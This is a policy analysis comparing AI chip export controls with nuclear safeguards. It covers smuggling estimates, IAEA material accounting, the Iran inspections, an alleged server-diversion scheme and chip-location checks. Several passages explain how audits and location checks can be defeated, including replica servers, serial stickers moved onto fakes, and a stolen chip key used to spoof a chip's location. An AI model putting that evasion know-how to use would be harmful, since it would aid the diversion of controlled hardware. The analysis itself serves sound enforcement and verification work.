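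Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling had gone undetected. It assumed that investigators had found between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, drawing partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption affects the estimate more than any other. If 200,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases really reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent.

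To make an estimate from the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gave a central estimate of 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the export side. Rival estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent. Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on earlier work by the think tank CNAS, which was also the starting point for a ChinaTalk projection. CNAS (2025) drew partly on 132 online listings in China and warned that sellers' claims about their stock were probably unreliable.

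Customs records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap would buy roughly 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, but large-scale smuggling is hard to doubt. The total amount smuggled remains uncertain by a factor of five.

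### Reversals over the H200

Besides smuggling, a chokepoint can open because the supplier decides to sell. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025, would have capped most countries' chip imports, partly to close routes into China. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), each capped country could have bought the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. The administration also restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July.

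In December 2025, President Trump approved H200 sales to China in return for a 25 percent cut for the government (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). The Justice Department announced a major case against chip smugglers the same day, according to The Wire China. A rule issued in January limited total shipments to China to half of equivalent US sales and required sellers to identify who would use the chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubt that officials can verify much of this once the chips are in China.

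By the end of May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to China, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to congressional committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 31 percent of the approvals were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so six months of approvals covered more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

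Few of the approved chips reached China at first, largely because Beijing withheld its own permission. The first H200s arrived only in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped.

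Congress may tighten the rules again. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agreement to add three measures to the annual defence bill. They would ban sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, require tracking of exported chips, and restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

Nuclear suppliers have made exceptions too, most notably in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from one of its main conditions, which required every member's agreement. The chip policy, by contrast, was reversed by one government alone, and companies deciding whether to build data centres or domestic chip factories have had to plan for another reversal.

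### Domestic chips and better methods

China can also make some substitutes for the chips it cannot buy. Huawei aimed to produce 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, but many had defects, and the supply was split among several developers. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would let China buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its factories were expected to make in 2026. Domestic production was growing but still far from fully replacing foreign chips. Some of that production also depended on the chokepoint. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

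Supporters of the H200 sales hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Tang and Tran found little sign that this had happened, because Beijing sometimes allowed imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of domestic chips. Export controls probably made China more determined to make its own chips, but loosening them has not reduced that determination.

Better training methods are a more basic kind of substitute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a competitive model at a much lower price than its US rivals after making better use of memory and training on synthetic data. CSIS cites DeepSeek as an example of leaks in the controls, because it used chips bought before the ban and smuggled ones. DeepSeek's success therefore does not show how far good methods could have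 taken it without those chips.

### Can governments control chips like fissile material?

The case for treating the two alike rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can build a frontier model without a large stock of advanced chips.
2. Only a few firms can make those chips, and a new maker would need many years to catch up.
3. Officials can notice when large numbers of chips go to the wrong place.
4. No other input can replace the chips, and the number required stays high.
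5. The supplier governments will keep the controls in place.

If all five hold, governments that control the chips can decide who builds frontier models.

The second premise is the strongest. The first holds for training a model, but not for a thief who copies a finished model's weights, because running the model takes far fewer chips. The third is doubtful while estimates of undetected smuggling vary so widely, though checks on chips' locations may help. Renting chips abroad has also been a way around the controls. The H200 approvals contradict the fifth premise.

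Plutonium and compute differ most on the fourth premise. The amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb has fallen only modestly since 1945, and no improvement in method will let someone build one from a few grams. But the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Chip controls can therefore delay a particular capability but cannot withhold it indefinitely, unless governments keep tightening the limits to cover increasingly ordinary computers.

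### What a leaky control is worth

Delay can still be useful. Suppose again that better methods halve the compute needed for a capability every year, and that everyone learns them at the same time. A developer with less compute will then reach the capability later by

$$\log_2\left(\frac{\text{leader's compute}}{\text{follower's compute}}\right)\text{ years}.$$

If the leader has eight times as much computing power, the delay is three years. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal and domestic sources by the end of 2025. Another 660,000 from smuggling would raise the total by 55 percent and, on these assumptions, shorten the delay by about seven and a half months. The calculation is crude, because a country's chips are not all available to one developer and the leader's methods may stay secret for a while. Even so, someone can believe the smuggling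 estimates and also support the controls, because by this calculation smuggling removes only part of the delay.

Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can also resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a buyer gets only half to two-thirds as many for the same money. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, whom Tavenner interviewed, accepts that preventing all smuggling is impossible and says enforcers should aim to break up large networks instead.

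Chatham House is more pessimistic. It argues that demand makes the controls hard to enforce, that progress depends less and less on raw computing power, and that countries gain from using AI widely as well as from having the best model. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It proposes adding limits on large training runs, restrictions on who can query advanced models and how much, and identity checks for cloud customers, because an adversary would find it harder to get round all of them at once.

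That conclusion is probably right, but it does not show that a single control has no value. Khan's network circumvented the nuclear controls, yet most of its customers were still delayed by years. A better argument against relying on chip controls is that as methods improve, building a given model takes fewer chips. This does limited damage if the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, because the leader can use the better methods too. It is a much bigger problem for stopping anyone from building a model that could help make a biological weapon, because the required number of chips eventually comes within reach of people whom no export control was designed to stop.

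The extra layers would help most against customers who depend on someone else's computers, and less against a foreign state. A government with smuggled chips in its own data centre doesn't have to pass a cloud provider's identity checks, and it can ignore another country's limits on training. If it also has a copy of the model, nobody else can limit its queries. Most of the protection against such a state would still come from restricting how many chips it can get.

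## Detecting diversion and concealment

Controls on uranium or chips work only if somebody notices when the goods go missing. Since the 1960s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, has looked for diversion, which is the movement of nuclear material from its declared use or place to a forbidden one. Its methods, known as safeguards, combine accounting, inspection and surveillance, and allow for the possibility that the government keeping the accounts is lying.

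### From declaration to inspection

A state that has renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA, along with the design of every plant that handles it. The plant's operator then measures what enters and leaves, and periodically measures everything inside. Inspectors use these figures to calculate the material unaccounted for:

$$\text{opening stock}+\text{receipts}-\text{shipments}-\text{closing stock}.$$

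A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and ends with 517 kg has 3 kg unaccounted for. A thief may have taken it, it may be stuck inside the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

Between measurements, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. The IAEA's traditional metal seal has a unique pattern of scratches inside, which staff photograph before use and check against the photograph when the seal comes back. If the seal on a container of measured plutonium is intact, inspectors do not have to measure the plutonium again. They call this "continuity of knowledge". If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they have to measure the material again.

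Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports and count the containers. They weigh some, point radiation detectors at others and send a few samples to a laboratory.

Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity of nuclear material within a set time, and these two goals determine how thorough their work has to be. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics have long called the plutonium figure too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg. The timeliness goal is the longest that inspectors should take to detect such a loss, and it depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three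 months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

### What measurement error can hide

Accounting works well for items that people can count, such as fuel rods, but much less well where plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid. A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, separates about 8,000 kg of plutonium. The IAEA expects a typical error (one standard deviation) of about 1 percent in its plutonium accounting for such a plant, which is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

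Suppose inspectors set the alarm so that a plant with no theft triggers it only one year in twenty. They would then have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg. If someone took 8 kg during the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent chance with no theft. A theft would have to reach about 264 kg for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

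Monthly balances make a quick theft easier to detect. Each covers about 667 kg, so the typical error falls to 6.7 kg, and the chance of detecting an 8 kg theft in one month rises to about one in three. But with twelve tests a year, a plant where nothing is stolen has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If a thief spreads the 8 kg over the year, the chance of at least one alarm rises only to 53 percent. At large plants, inspectors therefore depend on cameras, seals and instruments that monitor the tanks continuously.

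An accident at the THORP reprocessing plant in north-west England shows how long a large loss can go unnoticed even when nobody is trying to hide it. A broken pipe leaked about 160 kg of dissolved plutonium onto the floor of a sealed cell. Staff found the leak in April 2005 after the accounts showed a shortfall, but the pipe may have begun to fail the previous summer.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors rarely have time to test every item, so they choose some at random. If a share $f$ of the items is false, each check recognises a fake with probability $r$, and inspectors check $n$ items from a large stock, their chance of detecting at least one fake is

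$$1-(1-fr)^n.$$

If 5 percent of the items are false and the check always recognises a fake, inspectors who check 60 items at random have a $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one. If the check recognises a fake only one time in five, the chance falls to $1-0.99^{60}$, or about 45 percent. Inspectors would need almost 300 of these weaker checks to restore the 95 percent chance.

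The thief also decides how many items to falsify. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. If the thief takes 8 kg by emptying four cans, inspectors would have to check about 527 cans to have a 95 percent chance of finding an empty one. If the thief takes the same 8 kg by removing 200 grams from each of 40 cans, inspectors would need to check only about 72 for the same chance of detection, but they would need an instrument that reliably detects a 10 percent loss. Inspectors therefore run quick tests on many cans to find empty ones and precise tests on a few to find small shortages. These sample sizes assume that the thief can't predict which cans inspectors will choose.

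### Iraq's undeclared programme

These checks test whether a declaration is correct, but they do little to establish whether it is complete. Iraq exploited that gap in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly with large electromagnetic separators, a type the United States had abandoned after the 1940s. Some of this work was done at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not routinely enter.

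The programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, the inspectors photographed trucks driving away with parts of the separators while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement for states. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces to look for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

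Traces of enriched uranium are hard to remove. In 2003, Iran kept inspectors waiting for months before letting them take samples at a workshop in Tehran, and refitted the rooms in the meantime. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

### Inspection in Iran in late 2026

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and even basic inspection broke down after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). It contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, form or location.

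The IAEA (2025) reports that by November 2025 inspectors had returned and visited many of the sites that the attacks had missed. Another war began on 28 February 2026. In June, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that a new deal with Iran gave inspectors access, but Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister had just denied any such plan. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the November board meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. By then, inspectors had gone 17 months without verifying the stockpile of highly enriched uranium, for which the timeliness goal is one month.

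IAEA inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran told the UN nuclear agency that talks on inspections could not proceed while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also asked for assurances that information about its programme would stay confidential. These concerns have some basis, because a report on where a state stores its uranium would also help someone bomb it. But a state hiding uranium could give the same reasons,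 and outsiders cannot tell the difference without an inspection.

The agency noticed the loss of access immediately but cannot force its way in. Its board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that China and Russia can veto any sanctions.

### Dummy servers

Exporters of AI chips have no comparable system of accounts and seals. The US indictment over the alleged diversion of Supermicro servers, unsealed in March 2026, suggests that the checks they do have might be easy to defeat. What follows are allegations, and the three defendants are presumed innocent. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies them as a co-founder of the manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an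 outside broker.

According to prosecutors, the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The conspirators placed thousands of non-working replicas in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's compliance staff to find when they audited the stock in August 2025, and later set up some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded a broker and an associate using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and moving them onto the replicas and their boxes.

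| Alleged step | Safeguards principle it defeated | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False documents named the Southeast Asian company as the user | Compare a declaration with evidence that the declarer does not control | Power use and records at the supposed data centre |
| Servers left for China in unmarked boxes | Match every shipment with a receipt | Freight and customs records compared with sales |
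| Replicas stood in for the missing servers | Measure the item itself, not its appearance | Switching on a random sample |
| Serial number stickers moved to the replicas | Use identity marks and seals that show tampering | A secret key inside each chip |
| The conspirators prepared the warehouse before the government visit | Keep watch between inspections, and arrive without warning | Inspectors' own seals and cameras, and unannounced visits |

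The sampling formula shows that better checks would have helped far more than bigger samples. If every server in a warehouse is a replica, $f$ is 1, and inspecting ten servers with a check that recognises only one fake in five gives an 89 percent chance of catching at least one. If inspectors read only serial numbers, and all the numbers are genuine, $r$ is 0 and they could check ten thousand servers without finding a fake. The Justice Department does not say what the inspectors tested or whether the replicas fooled them.

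### Locating a chip by signal delay

A regulator could avoid warehouses altogether by asking the chip where it is. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that takes $t$ milliseconds puts the chip within

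$$\frac{t}{2}\times 200\text{ km}$$

of the landmark. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal sent by fibre from a landmark in Singapore needs at least 26 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return. If the chip's owner has told the regulator that it is in Singapore, the slow reply exposes the false claim. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a careful regulator would assume that a chip replying within 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away, which is still well short of China.

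The method is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive an answer within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the other side. Ordinary network equipment can easily add more delay than that, which would make honest owners fail the test. The regulator also has to decide how to treat a chip that doesn't respond, since a smuggler may have disconnected it or an honest distributor may be keeping it in a warehouse. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that signal delay gives little information while chips are in transit or storage.

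A more serious attack is to extract the chip's key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who does this can fake the chip's location. A small computer next to the landmark in Singapore could hold the key and answer on time while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. The check therefore depends on how well the manufacturer protects the key from someone who owns the chip and can take as long as they need to dismantle it.

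### Comparing the checks

In October 2026, three researchers at CSET compared five ways to locate chips: physical inspection, mail-in inspection, video inspection, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, methods that infer a position from the surrounding network, and signal delay. The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise, one of the three, told Tavenner that only physical inspection and signal delay met all four criteria. All the others failed on security. Avellar gives the example of an owner who uses AI to generate a false video feed for a remote inspector.

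The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two remaining methods, physical inspection and signal delay, would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspection never found more chips per dollar than signal delay. The result is probably robust on cost, because sending another message is much cheaper than sending another inspector. It is weaker evidence about how the methods would perform against smugglers who adapt, since a stolen key could make thousands of signal checks worthless at once. Feldgoise says that signal delay has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The team recommends keeping physical inspections for following up suspicious results.

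Avellar reaches a similar conclusion and suggests using signal delay as the first check, with a video or site inspection when something looks wrong. Combining the two methods is stronger than using either alone because they fail in different ways. An inspection can reveal that a server is missing even if someone has stolen its key, while the signal check can expose a decoy with a genuine serial number because the decoy can't sign a message.

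Location checks are worth running because a chip in China without a licence is a violation whoever is using it. But passing a check doesn't prove that the user is harmless. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is why some critics doubt that location is the right thing to measure.

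### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering whether to make such checks compulsory since May 2025, when members introduced the Chip Security Act. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that the company could meet them. Foster said they never put this in writing.

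The bill would let the Commerce Department choose mechanisms other than signal delay, such as site inspections or companies' statements about their own chips. Relying on those statements would repeat the weakness in the Supermicro case, where prosecutors say the buyer's paperwork was false.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, raises two good points about the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced, so an owner might have time to prepare the warehouse. It also gives the department a year to introduce the basic mechanisms, where the original bill gave 180 days. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and another two to require them. These are maximum periods,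 however, and officials could conduct "periodic" audits on dates chosen at random. The bill would also have the department require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, which would prevent companies from ignoring chips that stop responding.

On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes chip-tracking requirements. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the House could vote on it that week. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (Business Times, 2026) confirms that the Chip Security Act is in the House's final version and predicts that Congress will pass it within days. As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on that text.

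### Verifying agreements on AI

Verifying a treaty that limited AI development would require knowing what chips were doing as well as where they were. Researchers have published several detailed proposals for this, including Scher and Thiergart's report and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). Both assume that the adversary is a well-resourced government that has signed an agreement and intends to cheat. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and require inspectors to check them without learning a country's models, data or code. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments play a large part in developing AI and genuinely want an agreement to work.

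Baker and colleagues divide the problem much as nuclear inspectors did after Iraq. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing work is what the state says it is, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. For known data centres, both proposals rely on a form of material balance. Inspectors calculate how much computing the chips could have done, subtract the work they have verified, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden project.

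The remainder can be large for the same reason as in a plutonium plant. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about $10^{21}$ operations in a month, so 100,000 of them perform about $10^{26}$. If inspectors cannot explain 5 percent of that, the unexplained part is

$$0.05\times 10^{26}=5\times 10^{24}\text{ operations a month}.$$

In two months, that would be enough to train a model at the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. Inspectors also have no equivalent of a wipe test for chips. A chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same afterward as one used to answer customers' questions, unless something recorded the work at the time.

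Inspectors could verify the declared work by rerunning randomly chosen parts of it and comparing the results. Because the code and data are secret, they would need to do this in a data centre that both sides trusted, and neither side has an obvious place to put one.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence and argue that each, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | Evidence | Main gap in 2025 |
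|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip ran | Secure, openly vetted designs that leading chipmakers have adopted |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The taps, and a way to confirm that the traffic fits only the declared work |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and similar measurements | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and tests for faked work |
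| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Unknown effectiveness against loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Unknown effectiveness against skilled liars |
| National intelligence | Intercepts, agents and hacking | Findings that other countries find hard to check |

The six layers are described as largely independent, but they probably provide less redundancy than their number suggests. The network taps and the outside sensors would both need trusted computers to analyse their data. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

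Scher and Thiergart add a method that requires inspectors to know less about what the chips are computing. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires very little. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but restrict each group's connection to the outside. Each group could still serve customers but could not easily combine with others for a large training run. This would take only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access to check for extra cables. Better techniques for training across slow connections would make this method less effective.

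They also describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, checks its work and destroys the chip if someone tampers with the enclosure. They thought one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years, while most of the other technical methods needed years of research. They are optimistic mainly because access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in, but Iran has at times restricted nuclear inspectors' access.

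Baker and colleagues likewise expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress, and they recommend pilot projects and attempts to break the designs. Avellar suggests trying such methods in export enforcement. Smugglers would be an easier test than a state, but still a useful one, because if they can extract the keys from chips in a rented warehouse, an intelligence service with its own laboratories certainly can.

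## Testing defences by attacking them

Inspectors can carry out a compliance check to see whether the required measures exist, such as a fence of the right height. They can also run an attack test, in which they try to get past those measures to see whether they work. In March 1998, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) climbed the fences at six of ten locations at the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998), one of them also got a fake pistol past a security check in a backpack.

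The two methods can give opposite results at the same site. In an internal NRC review from 1998, *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View*, Gillespie, Ten Eyck and Beach concluded that most plants complied with their security plans but could not necessarily show that they could defeat the design basis threat. The NRC had approved those plans, and for years its staff treated them as the only basis for penalties. Staff said in the NRC's *Briefing on Safeguards Performance Assessment* (1999) that losing a mock attack therefore broke no rule, but that owners had fixed the weaknesses anyway.

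### How a mock attack on a nuclear plant works

In a force-on-force exercise, a mock assault team tries to reach vital equipment at a nuclear site. The NRC describes the usual sequence in a staff paper. Inspectors first spend a week on site, touring the plant, studying its defence plan and playing out attacks in tabletop exercises. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from active-duty special operations troops. Over the next two weeks the mock attackers rehearse, and the owner can object that a scenario is unrealistic or exceeds the design basis threat. The inspectors return for a second week to watch the attacks.

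The plant needs two guard forces, one to play the defenders in the exercise and one to keep protecting the site. Laser equipment simulates gunfire. The attackers try to "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. If either of two pumps can cool the core, for example, the target set includes both. The exercise is effective if the guards protect both pumps, marginal if they lose one before stopping the attackers, and ineffective if they lose both. Inspectors call an exercise indeterminate when something artificial, such as a referee's mistake, spoils the result.

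In 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed 33 exercises in 18 inspections. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. No year since 2018 had more than two ineffective exercises. The agency classed all of them as findings of very low security significance, even though the attackers had destroyed a whole target set in simulation.

### Cancellation and return

The results were much worse in the 1990s. Lyman's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 had failed to stop the mock attackers. In *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003), GAO reviewed the reports on all 80 evaluations held between 1991 and 2001 and found that owners had up to 12 months' notice to prepare. Plants lost at least one exercise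 in 10 (22 percent) of the 45 evaluations where the owner had added guards, training or barriers beyond the security plan, and in 19 (54 percent) of the 35 where the owner relied on the plan alone.

The effect of preparation is uncertain. An NRC official told GAO that plants used more guards than their plans required in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, by an average of 80 percent. The reports record extra guards in only 11 cases, so many of the 35 plants counted as unprepared had probably prepared too. Owners could legally send the extra guards home after the evaluation.

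The attackers were also weaker than the ones plants were supposed to stop. Most were off-duty guards or plant managers with no training in attack, and they usually carried rubber guns. The NRC never gave them every capability in the design basis threat. The official in charge told GAO that a full test would have produced so many defeats that the programme might have been eliminated. But the exercises ignored anything the control room could have done to keep the core cool, so a defeat didn't necessarily mean a real attack would have caused a meltdown.

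The NRC ended the exercises in September 1998 anyway. It cited a shrinking budget and doubts about its legal authority, and some owners had complained about the cost of preparing, which ranged from $140,000 to $800,000. Eleven NRC inspection officials objected in writing. Gillespie and his colleagues, who reviewed the objections, accepted that plans and performance had diverged. But they recommended stopping the exercises until the agency had decided whether it could require more than the approved plans.

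The Los Angeles Times reported the cancellation on 3 November. The next day, the NRC (1998) called such reports misleading because its compliance inspections were continuing, but those inspections did not address a complaint about the loss of attack tests. Within a week, NRC chairman Shirley Ann Jackson reinstated the programme. The NRC (1998) announced that the programme's purpose was to test the "actual efficacy" of the plants' security.

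Lyman recounts that the industry then proposed running the exercises itself while the NRC watched, and that the NRC was about to agree when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made any weakening of security unpopular. In 2005, Congress made the exercises a legal requirement. Under the U.S. Code, the NRC must evaluate security at least once every three years, using force-on-force exercises that simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable. It must also reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

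Conflicts of interest proved hard to remove. When the NRC relaunched the programme in 2004, the industry chose the security company Wackenhut, which also guarded about half the country's nuclear plants, to supply the mock attackers. In an inspector general's inquiry, *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program*, Rivera, Raspa and Mulley (2006) judged the precautions reasonable but found that nobody could guarantee complete separation between the attackers and the guards. Industry representatives had opposed a single standing team because they feared it would become too good at attacking plants and exceed the design basis threat.

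Scenarios also leaked. GAO observed three of the new exercises and reported that a lapse in one may have improved the guards' performance. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, two guards saw computer simulations of all four scenarios shortly before a test in 2003. POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New* quotes an inspector general's finding that guards in earlier years had learned which building and wall the attackers would choose. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into Y-12 and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department sent a team to test the guards, and *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (Friedman, 2012) reported that the test materials leaked within weeks of the break-in.

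### The April 2026 decision

In April 2026, the commissioners voted to hand the exercises to the plants' owners. Under the memo recording the decision, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the NRC will keep control of the exercises through the inspection cycle that ends in 2028, but owners may help write the scenarios. After that, each owner will run a single exercise while the NRC observes. The NRC will also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective.

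*Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposes two NRC-run exercises per inspection, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack. NRC staff also wanted to stop labelling exercise results. King argues that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that simulations and time-outs can distort the result. An ineffective exercise would no longer count as a deficiency in itself, but owners would still have to correct the weaknesses it exposed.

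In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), NRC official Jeremy Groom adds that owners know their plants best and can make the scenarios more realistic. He says the agency will still choose the target. The NRC expects the revised security inspections as a whole to need about half the previous resources, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

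Critics see the industry's old proposal coming back. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and says that they violate the 2005 law. That legal claim is arguable, because the law requires the NRC to conduct "security evaluations" that include exercises but lets it decide which precautions against conflicts of interest are necessary. The NRC could argue that observing an exercise counts as conducting an evaluation, but that is a strained reading of a law that Congress passed after the industry had proposed exactly this arrangement.

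The argument about labels has some merit, since an owner who expects a grade has a reason to haggle over the scenario. But an owner who writes the scenario still has a reason to make it easy, because a hard one may expose weaknesses that cost money to fix. The staff paper lists three protections against such conflicts, none of which applies when owners run their own exercises: independent mock attackers, standard laser equipment supplied by the NRC, and scenarios written by the NRC. The paper also reports that exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot readily see in written plans.

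Dropping the labels also makes a decline harder to notice. Under Safford's memo, the staff must adjust oversight promptly if performance gets significantly worse, but they will have no annual count of lost exercises to compare. The NRC had already said in a 2012 fact sheet that the exercises were not "pass/fail inspections", so it was able to treat them as a way of learning while still recording who won.

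The tests may become narrower too. King describes an industry-drafted scoring system that would limit how many of the design basis threat's capabilities a scenario can use. The staff also plans to stop simulating some tactics that are hard to stage fairly, such as entry through narrow unguarded openings, and to check those routes for compliance during ordinary inspections instead.

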